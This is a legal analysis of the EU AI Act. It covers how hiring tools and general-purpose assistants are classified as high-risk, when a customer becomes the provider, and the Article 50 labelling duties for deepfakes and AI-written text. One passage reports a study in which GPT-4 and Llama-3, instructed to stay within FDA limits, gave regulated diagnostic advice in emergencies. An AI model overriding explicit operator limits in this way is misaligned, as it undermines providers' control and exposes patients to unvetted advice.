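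A provider cannot obtain an exemption by dividing its product into parts. Suppose a vendor sells three modules, one to extract skills from CVs, one to compare them with the vacancy and one to sort the results. The skills extractor might be exempt on its own. But if the modules together materially influence decisions about individuals, the Commission treats them as one system, and it applies the same principle to linked actions by AI agents. A module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't shape the examination of an individual case. In the Snitem case, by contrast, the Court of Justice allowed a manufacturer to certify only the medical modules of a program. The difference makes sense because adding a dose checker to a hospital program doesn't make its recordkeeping module more dangerous, whereas a skills extractor supplies the facts on which a ranking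 depends.

### Profiling

A system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exemptions. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. AI systems always process data automatically, so the European Commission tells providers to ask whether the input includes personal data and whether they intend the system to evaluate people.

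Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may not involve predicting or judging anything about them. Assessing the risk that a shipment breaks import rules is not profiling, because the system evaluates goods rather than people.

The profiling exclusion matters most for systems that would otherwise qualify for an exemption. One system in the Commission's examples looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions, a task that could meet the third condition. But it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews. This is profiling, so the system remains high-risk even though it profiles recruiters rather than applicants. Another system is exempt because it audits past hiring decisions for bias using anonymised data and draws no conclusions about any identifiable recruiter or applicant.

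A provider that wants to check its customers' hiring for discrimination therefore has a reason to use anonymised records, but these will make it harder to tell a company which of its recruiters is discriminating.

### Three hiring tools

Suppose three vendors each sell recruiters a tool for one job. One ranks CVs, another converts CVs to a standard format, and the third schedules interviews. All three are AI systems because they use trained models. The European Commission discusses versions of each in its draft.

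| Step | CV ranker | CV format converter | Interview scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated product or safety component? | No | No | No |
| Use on the Annex III list? | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment |
| Does an exemption fit? | No, it scores and ranks applicants | Yes, preparatory task | Yes, narrow procedural task |
| Does it profile people? | Yes, it judges their suitability | No, it rearranges what they wrote | No, it matches calendars |
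| Result | High-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |

The ranker does not qualify for the exemption because its ranking is more than preparatory. Even if its vendor could show otherwise, the profiling rule would exclude it, because the ranker uses personal data to estimate how well someone would do a job.

The converter is exempt if it only changes file formats and puts degrees into standard categories without rating them. It becomes high-risk if the vendor adds a feature that writes a competence profile of each applicant and recruiters use the profiles to draw up their shortlist. The Commission is inconsistent about which exemption applies. It calls format conversion a preparatory task, but says that a similar tool, which organises CVs in a searchable database, performs a narrow procedural task, while citing the Act's provision for preparatory tasks. The inconsistency has little effect,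 because a task can meet both conditions and needs to meet only one.

A better objection to the converter's exemption is that if the program drops the second column of a CV, the applicant may lose an interview as surely as if it had given them a low score. The Commission looks mainly at whether a system evaluates people, so a program that makes mistakes without evaluating anyone can be exempt. An authority might argue that a converter with frequent errors materially influences decisions, but it would have to find the errors first, and until then the high-risk accuracy requirements would not apply to the tool.

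The interview scheduler in the Commission's example proposes times that suit both sides, sends reminders and records requests for things like sign language interpretation, which can reveal a disability. The tool is still exempt because it uses this information to arrange the interview, not to judge the candidate. If the vendor changed it to offer the earliest slots to the most promising candidates, it would be prioritising people, which the Commission treats as evaluating them.

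A tool that writes job descriptions is exempt from the high-risk class if a recruiter has set the tasks and qualifications and the tool only turns them into text. It is high-risk if it works out the necessary qualifications itself from a general description of the job, because it then helps to decide who can apply successfully. These tools all have a recruitment purpose but differ in how much they influence the decision, so Article 6 combines a purpose-based trigger with a test of what the system contributes.

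### What high-risk status requires

A high-risk system can go on the market if its provider meets the Act's requirements. The provider must manage risks, use training and testing data of suitable quality, keep technical documentation and logs, give deployers instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The provider also needs a quality management system, and after the sale it must monitor how the product performs and report serious incidents.

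The vendor also carries out the conformity assessment before the sale. The preamble to the European Union's July regulation indicates that only biometric systems in Annex III can currently require an outside assessor, so the vendor of the CV ranker would assess its own product.

The employer that buys the ranker is a deployer and has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants that the system is in use. Public bodies and certain private deployers must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, but a private company that uses AI only for hiring normally does not have to.

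The vendors of the converter and the scheduler avoid these requirements, but before the sale they must write down why their systems are exempt and do not profile anyone, and enter them in an EU database. The vendor of a tool that was never on the Annex III list, such as the one that flags discriminatory wording, has to do neither, although none of these tools is high-risk.

### Dates

The high-risk rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products and their safety components from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

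Under the European Union's July regulation, the high-risk requirements cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the date the requirements take effect. A system counts as already on the market if the provider first put that type and model on the market before that date. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of its CV ranker in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design to new customers in 2028 and later without meeting the requirements. This gives vendors a reason to launch before December 2027 and then change as little as possible, even though software should improve as people find its faults.

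The Commission's draft predates the amendment, so it still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for these older systems. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. An old CV-ranking program used by a town hall will therefore come under the rules, even though a private employer's copy may not.

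## Who decides what a general-purpose system is for?

Vendors sell a CV ranker or an interview scheduler for one job, and an official can find that job in the brochure. The vendor of a general chat assistant may promise help with almost any office task and never mention hiring. Article 3(12) of the AI Act ties a system's intended purpose to its provider's documents, but lawyers disagree about what follows when the documents are this broad.

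On the narrow reading, the provider's description determines what a system is for, so a high-risk use counts only if the provider put it forward. On the broad reading, an open-ended description also covers high-risk uses that are feasible and foreseeable, unless the provider has genuinely excluded them. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the question as unsettled before the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which adopt the broad reading in paragraph 12. The choice of reading determines whether the vendor or its customer must meet the high-risk requirements.

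### What the Act's text supports

The narrow reading starts from the definition, which covers the use that the provider intends "as specified in the information supplied by the provider". On this reading, a vendor that never mentions hiring has not specified it as a use. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, makes a version of this argument in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, a January 2025 article by the journalist Luca Bertuzzi. She says a provider could argue that it did not design its system for a high-risk purpose, and that failing to prevent a use is different from intending it. Savova accepts that the argument fails if the provider's own documents mention high-risk uses.

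Article 25(1)(c) supports the same conclusion. It covers someone who changes the purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", that was not previously high-risk. Lawmakers evidently expected some general-purpose systems to reach the market without being high-risk, even though customers could put them to high-risk uses.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a July 2026 amending regulation that also postponed the high-risk rules, bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if making such images is the system's intended purpose, or if the system's design or capabilities make them a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Since lawmakers listed foreseeable outcomes separately, they probably did not think that "intended purpose" already included them. This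 is only modest evidence about Article 6, because the lawmakers were writing about one prohibited practice and not interpreting that article.

Supporters of the broad reading can cite recital 85 in the Act's preamble, according to which general-purpose systems may be used as high-risk systems "by themselves". This suggests that a chat assistant can be high-risk even if nobody builds a product on top of it. But the recital also states that providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate with the providers of the high-risk systems concerned, which implies that the high-risk provider is often someone else.

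They can also cite Article 75(2), which applies when national authorities have good reason to think that a general-purpose system breaks the Act and deployers can use that system directly "for at least one purpose that is classified as high-risk". The authorities must then work with the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, to evaluate the system. The second condition depends on what deployers can do with the system, whatever the provider wrote about it, and Bertuzzi's article suggests that this might strengthen the regulators' position. But Article 75(2) is a rule about cooperation between authorities, and it does not establish that every such system must meet the high-risk requirements. The system might be breaking some other rule, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

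The best argument for the broad reading is that the definition counts sales material and statements. A company that promises help with any office task has, in the ordinary meaning of the words, promised help with ranking job applicants.

The Brain Products case is consistent with both readings. The Court of Justice put the manufacturer's stated purpose first, which favours the narrow reading, but the German court then required the restriction to be clear and not arbitrary. Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft similarly addresses whether a restriction is real.

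### Paragraph 12

Paragraph 12 concerns systems with multiple purposes, including general-purpose systems. The European Commission looks at how the provider presents the system in its instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, promotional and sales materials, or technical documentation. If the provider presents it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions", without consistently restricting its purpose or ruling out high-risk uses, the Commission deems the intended purpose to include those uses, which makes the system high-risk. The Commission says this applies "in particular" where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

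The list of documents includes contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which Article 3(12) does not name. They can therefore serve as evidence of purpose, for or against the provider.

Under paragraph 12, a provider cannot rule out a use simply by excluding it if its "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" provides for or promotes that use. For example, a ban on recruitment uses in a vendor's terms of service would not be enough if its website showed a personnel officer asking the assistant for the five best candidates. The provider has to describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all its materials. This matters in practice because, as DLA Piper notes, many providers of general-purpose systems explicitly mention human resources, recruitment, legal research and public sector decisions in their marketing.

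A harder case is a vendor whose website promises help with "any task" but gives no hiring example, and whose terms of service exclude hiring. It is unclear whether such a general promise "effectively provides for" hiring. But the Commission wants limits to appear in all of a vendor's documents, so a cautious vendor would repeat the exclusion in its sales material.

Law firms have described the rule in stronger and weaker terms. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), an open-ended purpose "may potentially be deemed" to include high-risk uses, but the Commission wrote "will be deemed". DLA Piper calls the rule a presumption. If so, the provider can avoid it through its documents, but under paragraph 12 it cannot do so by showing that its customers never rank applicants.

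According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the draft keeps the rule that foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose. Paragraph 12 is consistent with that rule if a foreseeable use counts as misuse when the provider has properly excluded it and as intended when the provider has left it open.

A vendor would have to meet the high-risk requirements for each use on the Annex III list that its assistant can perform and that it has not excluded. Boine and Rolnick's objection to the 2021 proposal, that the provider of GPT-3 could not know on whom people would use it, also applies here. A vendor therefore has a strong reason to exclude every listed use. Under the Council's draft of May 2022, it could have done so in the instructions alone, but under paragraph 12 it must also stop advertising those uses.

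### Objections to the draft

When the Commission's consultation closed in July, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups were concerned the draft guidelines would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents large software companies, made the case in the most detail. BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) argues that paragraph 12 and two others effectively abolish the category of general-purpose systems. BSA wants the Commission to consider providers' usage policies and contracts, and to give examples of sufficiently consistent limits. It also proposes that a system should not be high-risk if its provider clearly presents it as general-purpose and not specifically designed for high-risk uses.

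The request for examples is reasonable, since the Commission gives none in paragraph 12. The proposed test would remove nearly all general assistants from the high-risk category, because hardly any vendor designs one specifically for hiring or credit. A vendor could then advertise its assistant to HR departments, state that it was not designed for them, and leave the duties to its customers.

In September, BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argued that paragraph 12 turns a purpose test into a capability test. It argued that a general-purpose system would be high-risk unless its provider prevented every foreseeable high-risk use, which no provider can technically do. This overstates the draft. Paragraph 12 requires the provider to limit or exclude high-risk uses in its materials, not to make them impossible. A provider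 can control its own advertising even if it cannot stop a customer from uploading CVs.

BSA has a stronger point about the phrase "feasible and reasonably foreseeable", which makes classification depend partly on capability. If two models were advertised in the same broad terms, one that can write only slogans would not be high-risk, but a more capable one would. BSA asks the Commission to delete the sentence containing the phrase, but this might leave its members worse off. The preceding sentence already deems a broadly presented system high-risk if its provider has not excluded high-risk uses. Without the reference to feasibility, a vendor would lose its best argument that a use its assistant cannot perform should not count.

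Small developers have a different interest, because many of them build narrow products on someone else's general-purpose model. ACT's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), from a trade association for such firms, asks the Commission to confirm that classification depends on the product's stated purpose, not the underlying model's theoretical capabilities. ACT relies on the wording of paragraph 12 rather than asking the Commission to drop it, and wants assurance that a developer who clearly limits a product in all its materials will be safe. The draft seems to support ACT on this, since the developer of a recipe app built on a powerful model does not present it as broadly applicable.

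Civil society groups put more weight on the customer's position. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the digital rights organisation CDT Europe pointed out that general-purpose models may become high-risk in use even if the original provider did not intend it. It asked the Commission to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose takes on the provider's responsibilities. ACT made almost the same request because it worried that ordinary configuration or fine-tuning might unexpectedly make its members providers.

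Gardhouse and colleagues welcome paragraph 12 as "much-needed clarity". They worry that, without it, AI agents with a serious effect on people could escape the high-risk rules because nobody can say in advance what they will be used for.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market or substantially modifies such a system. Under point (c), it also takes on those duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system that is not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk.

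Point (c) fits awkwardly with the definition of intended purpose. If the purpose is whatever the provider specified in its documents, a customer who types a new request into a chat window has not changed it. The provision makes sense only if using a system outside its specified purpose can count as changing that purpose. BSA takes this view and would apply it whenever a customer puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use.

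In a hypothetical example from Bertuzzi's article, Microsoft forbids customers to use its Copilot assistant for filtering job applications, but an employee of a client company does so anyway. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, calls the provision a "massive time bomb" because the company might become a high-risk provider without its management knowing. A rejected applicant could find out by requesting their data under EU privacy law. The company could then face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A court might decide that an employee's use in breach of company policy does not count as use by the company, but neither the Act nor the draft settles this. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

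Article 25(2) deals with the original provider once a customer has taken its place. The original provider is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system", but it must cooperate closely with the new one. The 2024 text already contained this duty in general terms, and the European Union's 2026 amendment spells out what it includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient for the new provider to assess whether it complies
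- information about the system's known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

These duties partly solve the problem of an employer that cannot document how somebody else's model was trained. But the amendment keeps an exemption for an original provider that has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A vendor that forbids hiring uses therefore has no such duties to an employer that ignores the ban.

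This exemption is defensible as fair, since the vendor warned its customer. But it gives vendors a second reason to exclude everything, and it withholds help in the cases where the new provider is least likely to be prepared. It is also carelessly drafted. It provides that "this paragraph" does not apply, which, taken literally, includes the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. A vendor that had clearly excluded hiring would then remain a provider, while one that had not would be released. The rest of the sentence refers only to cooperation and documentation, so lawmakers almost certainly meant to remove only those duties.

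### How much Article 25(1)(c) still does

Paragraph 12 and Article 25 would usually apply to different systems, although BSA argues that they cannot be reconciled because the Act already makes the customer responsible for a change of purpose. Point (c) of Article 25 covers only systems that were not already high-risk. If a vendor leaves hiring open, paragraph 12 makes its assistant high-risk from the start, so an employer that ranks applicants with it has not changed its purpose and remains a deployer. If the vendor properly excludes hiring, the assistant is not high-risk because of hiring, and an employer that uses it for hiring falls under point (c).

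Point (c) then has a smaller role than on the narrow reading, where it would cover nearly every high-risk use of a general assistant. It would still apply to customers who disregard a proper exclusion, and to narrow tools, for instance if an employer reconfigured an interview scheduler to decide which candidates get an interview.

Together, these rules leave a gap. Suppose a vendor promotes its assistant for hiring and properly excludes credit scoring, but a shop uses it to decide which customers may pay in instalments. Point (c) does not literally apply, because the assistant is already high-risk due to hiring. The shop might still become a provider under the rule on substantial modification, but that rule requires a change to the system, and the shop has only typed a different request. On this reading, neither company has a provider's duties for the credit scoring, although the vendor has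 them for hiring. The Commission could close the gap in its guidelines on Article 25 by treating each high-risk purpose separately.

### The 200 applicants again

In the hiring example, the personnel officer does the same thing whichever reading is right, but who becomes responsible as provider differs, depending on the vendor's materials. The table assumes that asking for a ranking counts as changing the system's purpose.

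| What the vendor's materials contain | Provider on the narrow reading | Provider under paragraph 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with writing and research, no mention of hiring | Employer | Unclear: "writing and research" may be a limit or may describe nearly everything |
| Help with any office task, no exclusions | Employer | Vendor |
| Help with any office task, with one line in the terms excluding hiring | Employer, without the vendor's help | Probably the vendor, since the exclusion is not in all its materials |
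| Hiring clearly excluded everywhere | Employer, without the vendor's help | Employer, without the vendor's help |
| An example of ranking applicants | Vendor | Vendor |

The readings differ only when the vendor has been vague, so Paragraph 12 penalises vagueness. This seems sensible, since the vendor can easily remove the doubt and the employer can't. Where the vendor is the provider, the employer has only the lighter duties of a deployer.

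The fourth row is the least satisfactory for the applicants. The employer would have to carry out a conformity assessment before using the assistant to rank them, but it has no right to the vendor's documentation, and the officer probably finishes the ranking within a few hours. The law would clearly make the employer responsible, though the employer can hardly do what the law requires.

The choice also affects which authority can act. Under Article 75(1), as the European Union amended it in July, the AI Office alone supervises the provider of a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company developed both. Critical infrastructure is among the exceptions, but hiring is not. If the assistant were ChatGPT and OpenAI were the high-risk provider, the AI Office would supervise it. An employer that became the provider would not have developed the model, so a national authority would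 apparently supervise it. A national authority that suspected OpenAI could ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office would have up to four months to say whether it will. Article 75(2) remains in force, but it now seems to matter mainly for general-purpose systems that one company builds on another's model.

### Usage policies as evidence

An AI company's usage policy sets out what customers may not do with its products. The policies of two large companies show how hard these exclusions are to classify. Companies revise their policies often, so the comparison below uses versions from autumn 2025.

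OpenAI's usage policies, which took effect in October 2025, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. The areas include employment, credit, legal matters and medicine, and much of the list resembles Annex III. The policies also prohibit tailored legal or medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 treats employment, finance, law and healthcare as high-risk uses. For these uses, a qualified professional must review the output and the customer must disclose the use of AI, but only when the output goes to consumers, not in dealings between businesses.

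OpenAI and Anthropic both set conditions on hiring uses, but neither excludes the ranking of job applicants. A personnel officer who looks at the ranking before inviting the top ten arguably meets OpenAI's condition. Anthropic's requirements may not apply, because the ranking goes to the employer and not to a consumer.

This weakens their position on either reading of the Act. Under paragraph 12, a policy that allows hiring with human review does not exclude a high-risk use, and the Commission says elsewhere in the draft that human review doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. On the narrow reading, a regulator could argue, as Bertuzzi anticipates, that a provider that includes a high-risk use in its policy has knowingly accepted it as a function of the product. The regulator could then treat a clause the company wrote to make hiring safer as evidence that it intended its product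 for hiring.

Companies can respond by banning high-risk uses, and Bertuzzi reported in January 2025 that some already were. Savova said that the most advanced customers examine usage policies when they negotiate licences, and Victoria Hordern of the law firm Taylor Wessing thought providers might advertise the uses they permit. An employer might then choose a weaker assistant because its vendor accepts responsibility for its use in hiring.

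Vendors might also try to sell selected clients permission for a use they otherwise ban. In Bertuzzi's example, OpenAI bans CV screening in ChatGPT except for a few valuable clients, which raises the question of whether all of ChatGPT would become high-risk. One answer is that the two versions are different systems because they have different purposes. This argument is strongest if the vendor gives the permitted version its own instructions, documentation and contracts. If the only difference is a letter to a few clients, the public exclusion looks less consistent, and paragraph 12 requires consistency.

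### Whether telling the model is enough

A vendor could go further than its documents and instruct the model itself to stay within certain limits. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested this kind of instruction in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published criteria for the exemption. The researchers put these criteria into prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, then gave the models clinical scenarios.

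The models largely kept to the criteria when asked about preventive care, but in time-critical emergencies they readily gave specific diagnostic or treatment advice of the kind the FDA would regulate as a device's output.

Both models are now several generations old, and the researchers tested written instructions without the other safeguards a company can build around a product. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often a current assistant would break such a limit. It does show that a model can break a legal limit stated in plain words, even in the cases where the limit matters most.

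Paragraph 12 concerns how a provider describes its system, so it does not address this problem. Freshfields concludes from the draft that a provider is not protected if its description does not match what the system does. That goes beyond the wording of paragraph 12, which compares a provider's exclusion with its own marketing, not with its customers' behaviour. A vendor that excludes hiring in every document, but whose assistant ranks applicants for anyone who asks, would seem to comply. If the vendor knows that thousands of customers use the assistant this way every week, the Commission could still ask whether it has really excluded hiring, but would need evidence of actual use.

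## When does EU law require a label because of what content is for?

Article 50 of the AI Act, which contains the Act's transparency duties, requires a label when somebody publishes AI-written text in order to inform the public. That purpose may not exist until the day of publication, whereas a vendor's documents usually determine whether a system is high-risk before anyone uses it. The other duties in Article 50 have other triggers.

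| Duty | Who owes it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI, 50(1) | Provider | The provider intends the system to interact directly with people |
| Put machine-readable marks on output, 50(2) | Provider | The system generates or alters images, audio, video or text |
| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or categorising them from biometric data, 50(3) | Deployer | The system's function |
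| Disclose deepfakes, 50(4) | Deployer | The content looks real and isn't |
| Disclose AI-written text, 50(4) | Deployer | Publication to inform the public on matters of public interest |

The main guide to these duties is the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission approved the English text on 20 July, two weeks before the duties began. Its cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), explains that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The official web page, last updated in November, now describes them as adopted.

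### Marking what a system generates

Article 50(2) requires a provider to mark its system's output in a form that software can read, such as a watermark or metadata, and to make a means of detecting the marks available. The duty covers systems that can generate or alter content, so its trigger is close to capability-based. In the European Commission's example of a deepfake on a family's Christmas card, the family doesn't have to disclose the deepfake because its use is personal, but the provider must still mark the picture. In the hiring example, the assistant's written comparison of the candidates should also carry a mark, although nobody will publish it.

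The main exceptions depend on how much the system changes the content. Correcting grammar, cropping a photo or translating a text needs no mark, but summarising a text needs one because the Commission regards a summary as a change of meaning. If a system makes both minor and larger changes, the exception covers only the minor ones.

Some exemptions from the labelling duty still depend on what the content is for. The Commission exempts messages that only machines will read, and some technical output that a business keeps to a limited group of its own staff. The business exemption does not cover consumer-facing systems, and the provider and deployer cannot rely on their intentions alone but need safeguards against foreseeable misuse, such as access controls. This is stricter than paragraph 12 of the draft high-risk guidelines, under which a provider only has to state its limits clearly and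 consistently.

### Deepfakes, art and satire

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, things, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A deployer must disclose a deepfake in a way that people can see or hear, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough. The deployer's motive does not matter. The European Commission treats a realistic synthetic video of a chief executive congratulating employees as a deepfake, even though the company means no harm.

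Context matters because it affects what an audience will believe. An advertisement in which mice argue about cheese is not a deepfake, but an AI image that makes a product look better than it is can be one. The Commission also interprets "existing" to include people and events that could plausibly exist. This reading makes sense given the aim of preventing deception, but it goes beyond the word's ordinary meaning, and a deployer could challenge it in court.

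A deepfake's purpose can affect how it must be disclosed. A lighter rule applies to deepfakes that form part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work or programme". The deployer must still disclose them, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. "Evidently" means that an artist's private intention is not enough. The Commission looks at the work's style, where it appears and what the audience expects. A film with a digitally de-aged actor qualifies, as does an altered picture that clearly mocks a politician's decisions, but a video in which a realistic synthetic influencer only demonstrates a sponsored product does not. If a deepfake is both informative and creative, the ordinary disclosure rule applies.

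The text rule has no equivalent. AI-written satire about a minister either falls outside the rule, because its purpose is to amuse, or has to meet it in full. The Commission puts fantasy novels outside the rule but gives no example of satirical text. It counts communicating opinions as informing the public, so political satire could easily fall inside the rule.

### The text rule, phrase by phrase

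The text rule covers deployers whose AI system "generates or manipulates" text that is "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". It applies only to professional users, but the European Commission says these include anyone who regularly earns money from the activity, such as a blogger with steady advertising income.

A text may need a label even if AI wrote or altered only part of it. One of the Commission's examples is a lifestyle article about diets and disease in which AI altered only some parts. The rule's treatment of light editing is less clear, because the exception for standard editing belongs to the marking duty, not the labelling duty. The Commission considers a translation too minor a change to need a mark. But it lists a translated article as exempt from labelling if a person has reviewed the translation, which implies that a news site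 would have to label an unreviewed one.

A text is "published" if an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, at the same time or one after another, whether or not they pay. The Commission takes this test by analogy from Court of Justice cases on broadcasting and copyright. Business correspondence, company intranet pages and posts in a small closed chat group do not count as published.

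"Informing the public" means communicating knowledge, opinions or facts, and some short texts contain too little of these to count. The Act does not specify whose purpose matters, and the Commission leaves this open by attributing the purpose to the text. The deployer's purpose is the natural choice, because the deployer has the duty to label and, as the Commission explains elsewhere, decides what to use the system for. An official would probably infer that purpose from the kind of text and where it appeared, and none of the Commission's examples depends on what a publisher was thinking.

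A matter is of "public interest" if it is relevant to society at large, even if only locally, and merits public debate or scrutiny. The Commission's list includes politics, public services, the courts, health, the environment and consumer safety, as well as economic, scientific and cultural developments that people may debate. The list is so broad that little serious non-fiction clearly falls outside it.

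The Commission leaves advertisements and product descriptions outside the labelling rule unless they make claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The company is trying to sell something in both cases, so the subject rather than the purpose decides whether the content needs a label.

### Human review and editorial responsibility

A deployer does not have to label a text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

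The European Commission interprets the first condition strictly. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance of the text, including at least its factual accuracy. A spell-check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system doesn't count, and neither does an editorial policy that nobody applies. If AI makes substantive changes to the text after the editor has signed it off, the exemption no longer applies.

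Under the second condition, a person or organisation must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission adds that readers should be able to find their name and contact details easily, for example in a website's terms and conditions. The exemption does not cover a self-published, AI-written book about climate change that no competent person has reviewed.

Human review can exempt a text from labelling, but it does not change the class of a high-risk system such as a CV ranker. This difference is defensible because an editor who checks an article's facts removes much of the danger that a label warns about. The exemption also means readers cannot assume a human wrote an unlabelled article. For a publisher with working editors, the exemption will often matter more than the definition of purpose, because the publisher can have every text reviewed and not have to decide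 whether its purpose requires a label.

### The code of practice and the dates

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling on 10 June 2026. Independent experts drew it up, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). The Commission's guidelines define which content the duties cover, and the code sets out practical steps for meeting them. The code matters for the text rule mainly through the review exemption. A deployer without its own newsroom standards, such as a bank or a charity, can follow the code to show that it properly reviews its texts.

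The European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that signing the code provides legal certainty, and that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information. But the preamble to the European Union's July amendment states that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity, so a signatory can still be in breach. As under the high-risk rules, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the lower of the two limits applies to smaller companies.

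The Article 50 duties have applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems already on the market. The only exception was that providers of generative systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. The relief for high-risk systems launched before December 2027 does not extend to Article 50.

The European Commission uses the creation date as the cut-off for deepfakes and the publication date for text. A deepfake made before 2 August 2026 needs no label, but an AI-written text needs one if a deployer publishes it on or after that date, even if it was written months earlier, unless the review exemption applies. This follows from the triggers, since a deepfake can mislead as soon as someone makes it, but a text has no publication purpose until someone decides to publish it.

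### Who fixes the purpose, and when

Suppose a news site uses an AI assistant to write an article about a town council's budget vote. The company that runs the site, not the journalist who typed the request, is the deployer, and it sets the article's purpose when it publishes. The company must label the article unless an editor has checked the facts and the company takes responsibility for it. If the site's software then rewrites the opening paragraph to attract more readers, the company must get the article reviewed again or add a label.

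A press release is harder to classify because it is partly news and partly advertising. The European Commission gives no example of one, but its other examples suggest which releases need a label. A release about a new sofa colour resembles a product description and probably doesn't need one. A release about a product recall or a listed company's results probably does need a label, unless a suitably qualified person has reviewed it and the company takes responsibility for it.

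A company sets a text's purpose when it releases the text to the public. If a public relations agency used AI to write the text and the company had no say in that use, the agency is probably the deployer. When a deployer's text reaches the public through others, the Commission expects the deployer to take proportionate steps, for example in its contracts, to make sure the label reaches readers. A newspaper that only reprints the release is not a deployer, so it has no duty under the Act to add a missing label.

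A council that posts an AI-written notice about changes to rubbish collection is informing the public about a public service, and it chooses that purpose when it posts the notice. The notice needs no label if an official with relevant knowledge has checked it and the council takes responsibility for it. If a council instead connects an AI system to its flood sensors and lets it post warnings by itself, the council chooses the purpose when it sets up the system, before the system writes any warnings. Each warning needs a label because nobody reviews it before the public sees it.

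A private email can take on a public purpose after it is sent. If an engineer at a water company uses an AI assistant to write to a client about lead in a school's pipes, the email needs no label because it is business correspondence. If the company later puts the email on its website to inform parents, the purpose has changed, and the company must label the text or have it properly reviewed.

If the client posts the email instead, it seems nobody has to label it. The client had no control over the AI system and so is not a deployer, while the water company is a deployer but did not publish the email. The Act does not specify who has to do the publishing, so an authority could argue that the company still has to disclose that AI wrote it. The Commission's approach to deepfakes suggests otherwise, since deployers do not have to consider how third parties might spread the content beyond its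 foreseeable audience. The provider's machine-readable mark, if it survives copying, may be the only remaining sign that AI wrote the email.

The least settled case is the AI summary that a search engine shows above its results, for example when someone asks whether a vaccine is safe for a child. The European Commission puts a chatbot's news summary outside the text rule if only the person who asked for it can see it, and a summary written for one search looks much the same. But if the search company stores one summary and shows it to everybody who asks the same question, many unrelated people read the same text one after another, which fits the Commission's test for publication. By contrast, an AI summary of an article about a council decision is within the rule when it appears on a newspaper's website.

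The user chooses the subject by asking the question, but the company decided to inform people through summaries when it designed the feature, so the company is the more plausible deployer. A parent searching at home is excluded anyway because the use is personal. If the text rule applies, the company would have to label the summaries, since it could hardly rely on human review for text that its system writes in seconds. The provider of the system must put machine-readable marks on the summaries whether or not the text rule applies. The European Commission gives its AI Office responsibility for AI systems built into very large search engines, so the AI Office may be the first authority to decide whether a stored summary counts as published.

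## What triggers a label under Chinese rules?

Chinese labelling duties depend mainly on the kind of service that produced the content and on whether somebody posts it online. A blogger in China would therefore not have to decide whether an AI-written text informs the public on a matter of public interest, as a blogger in the EU does.

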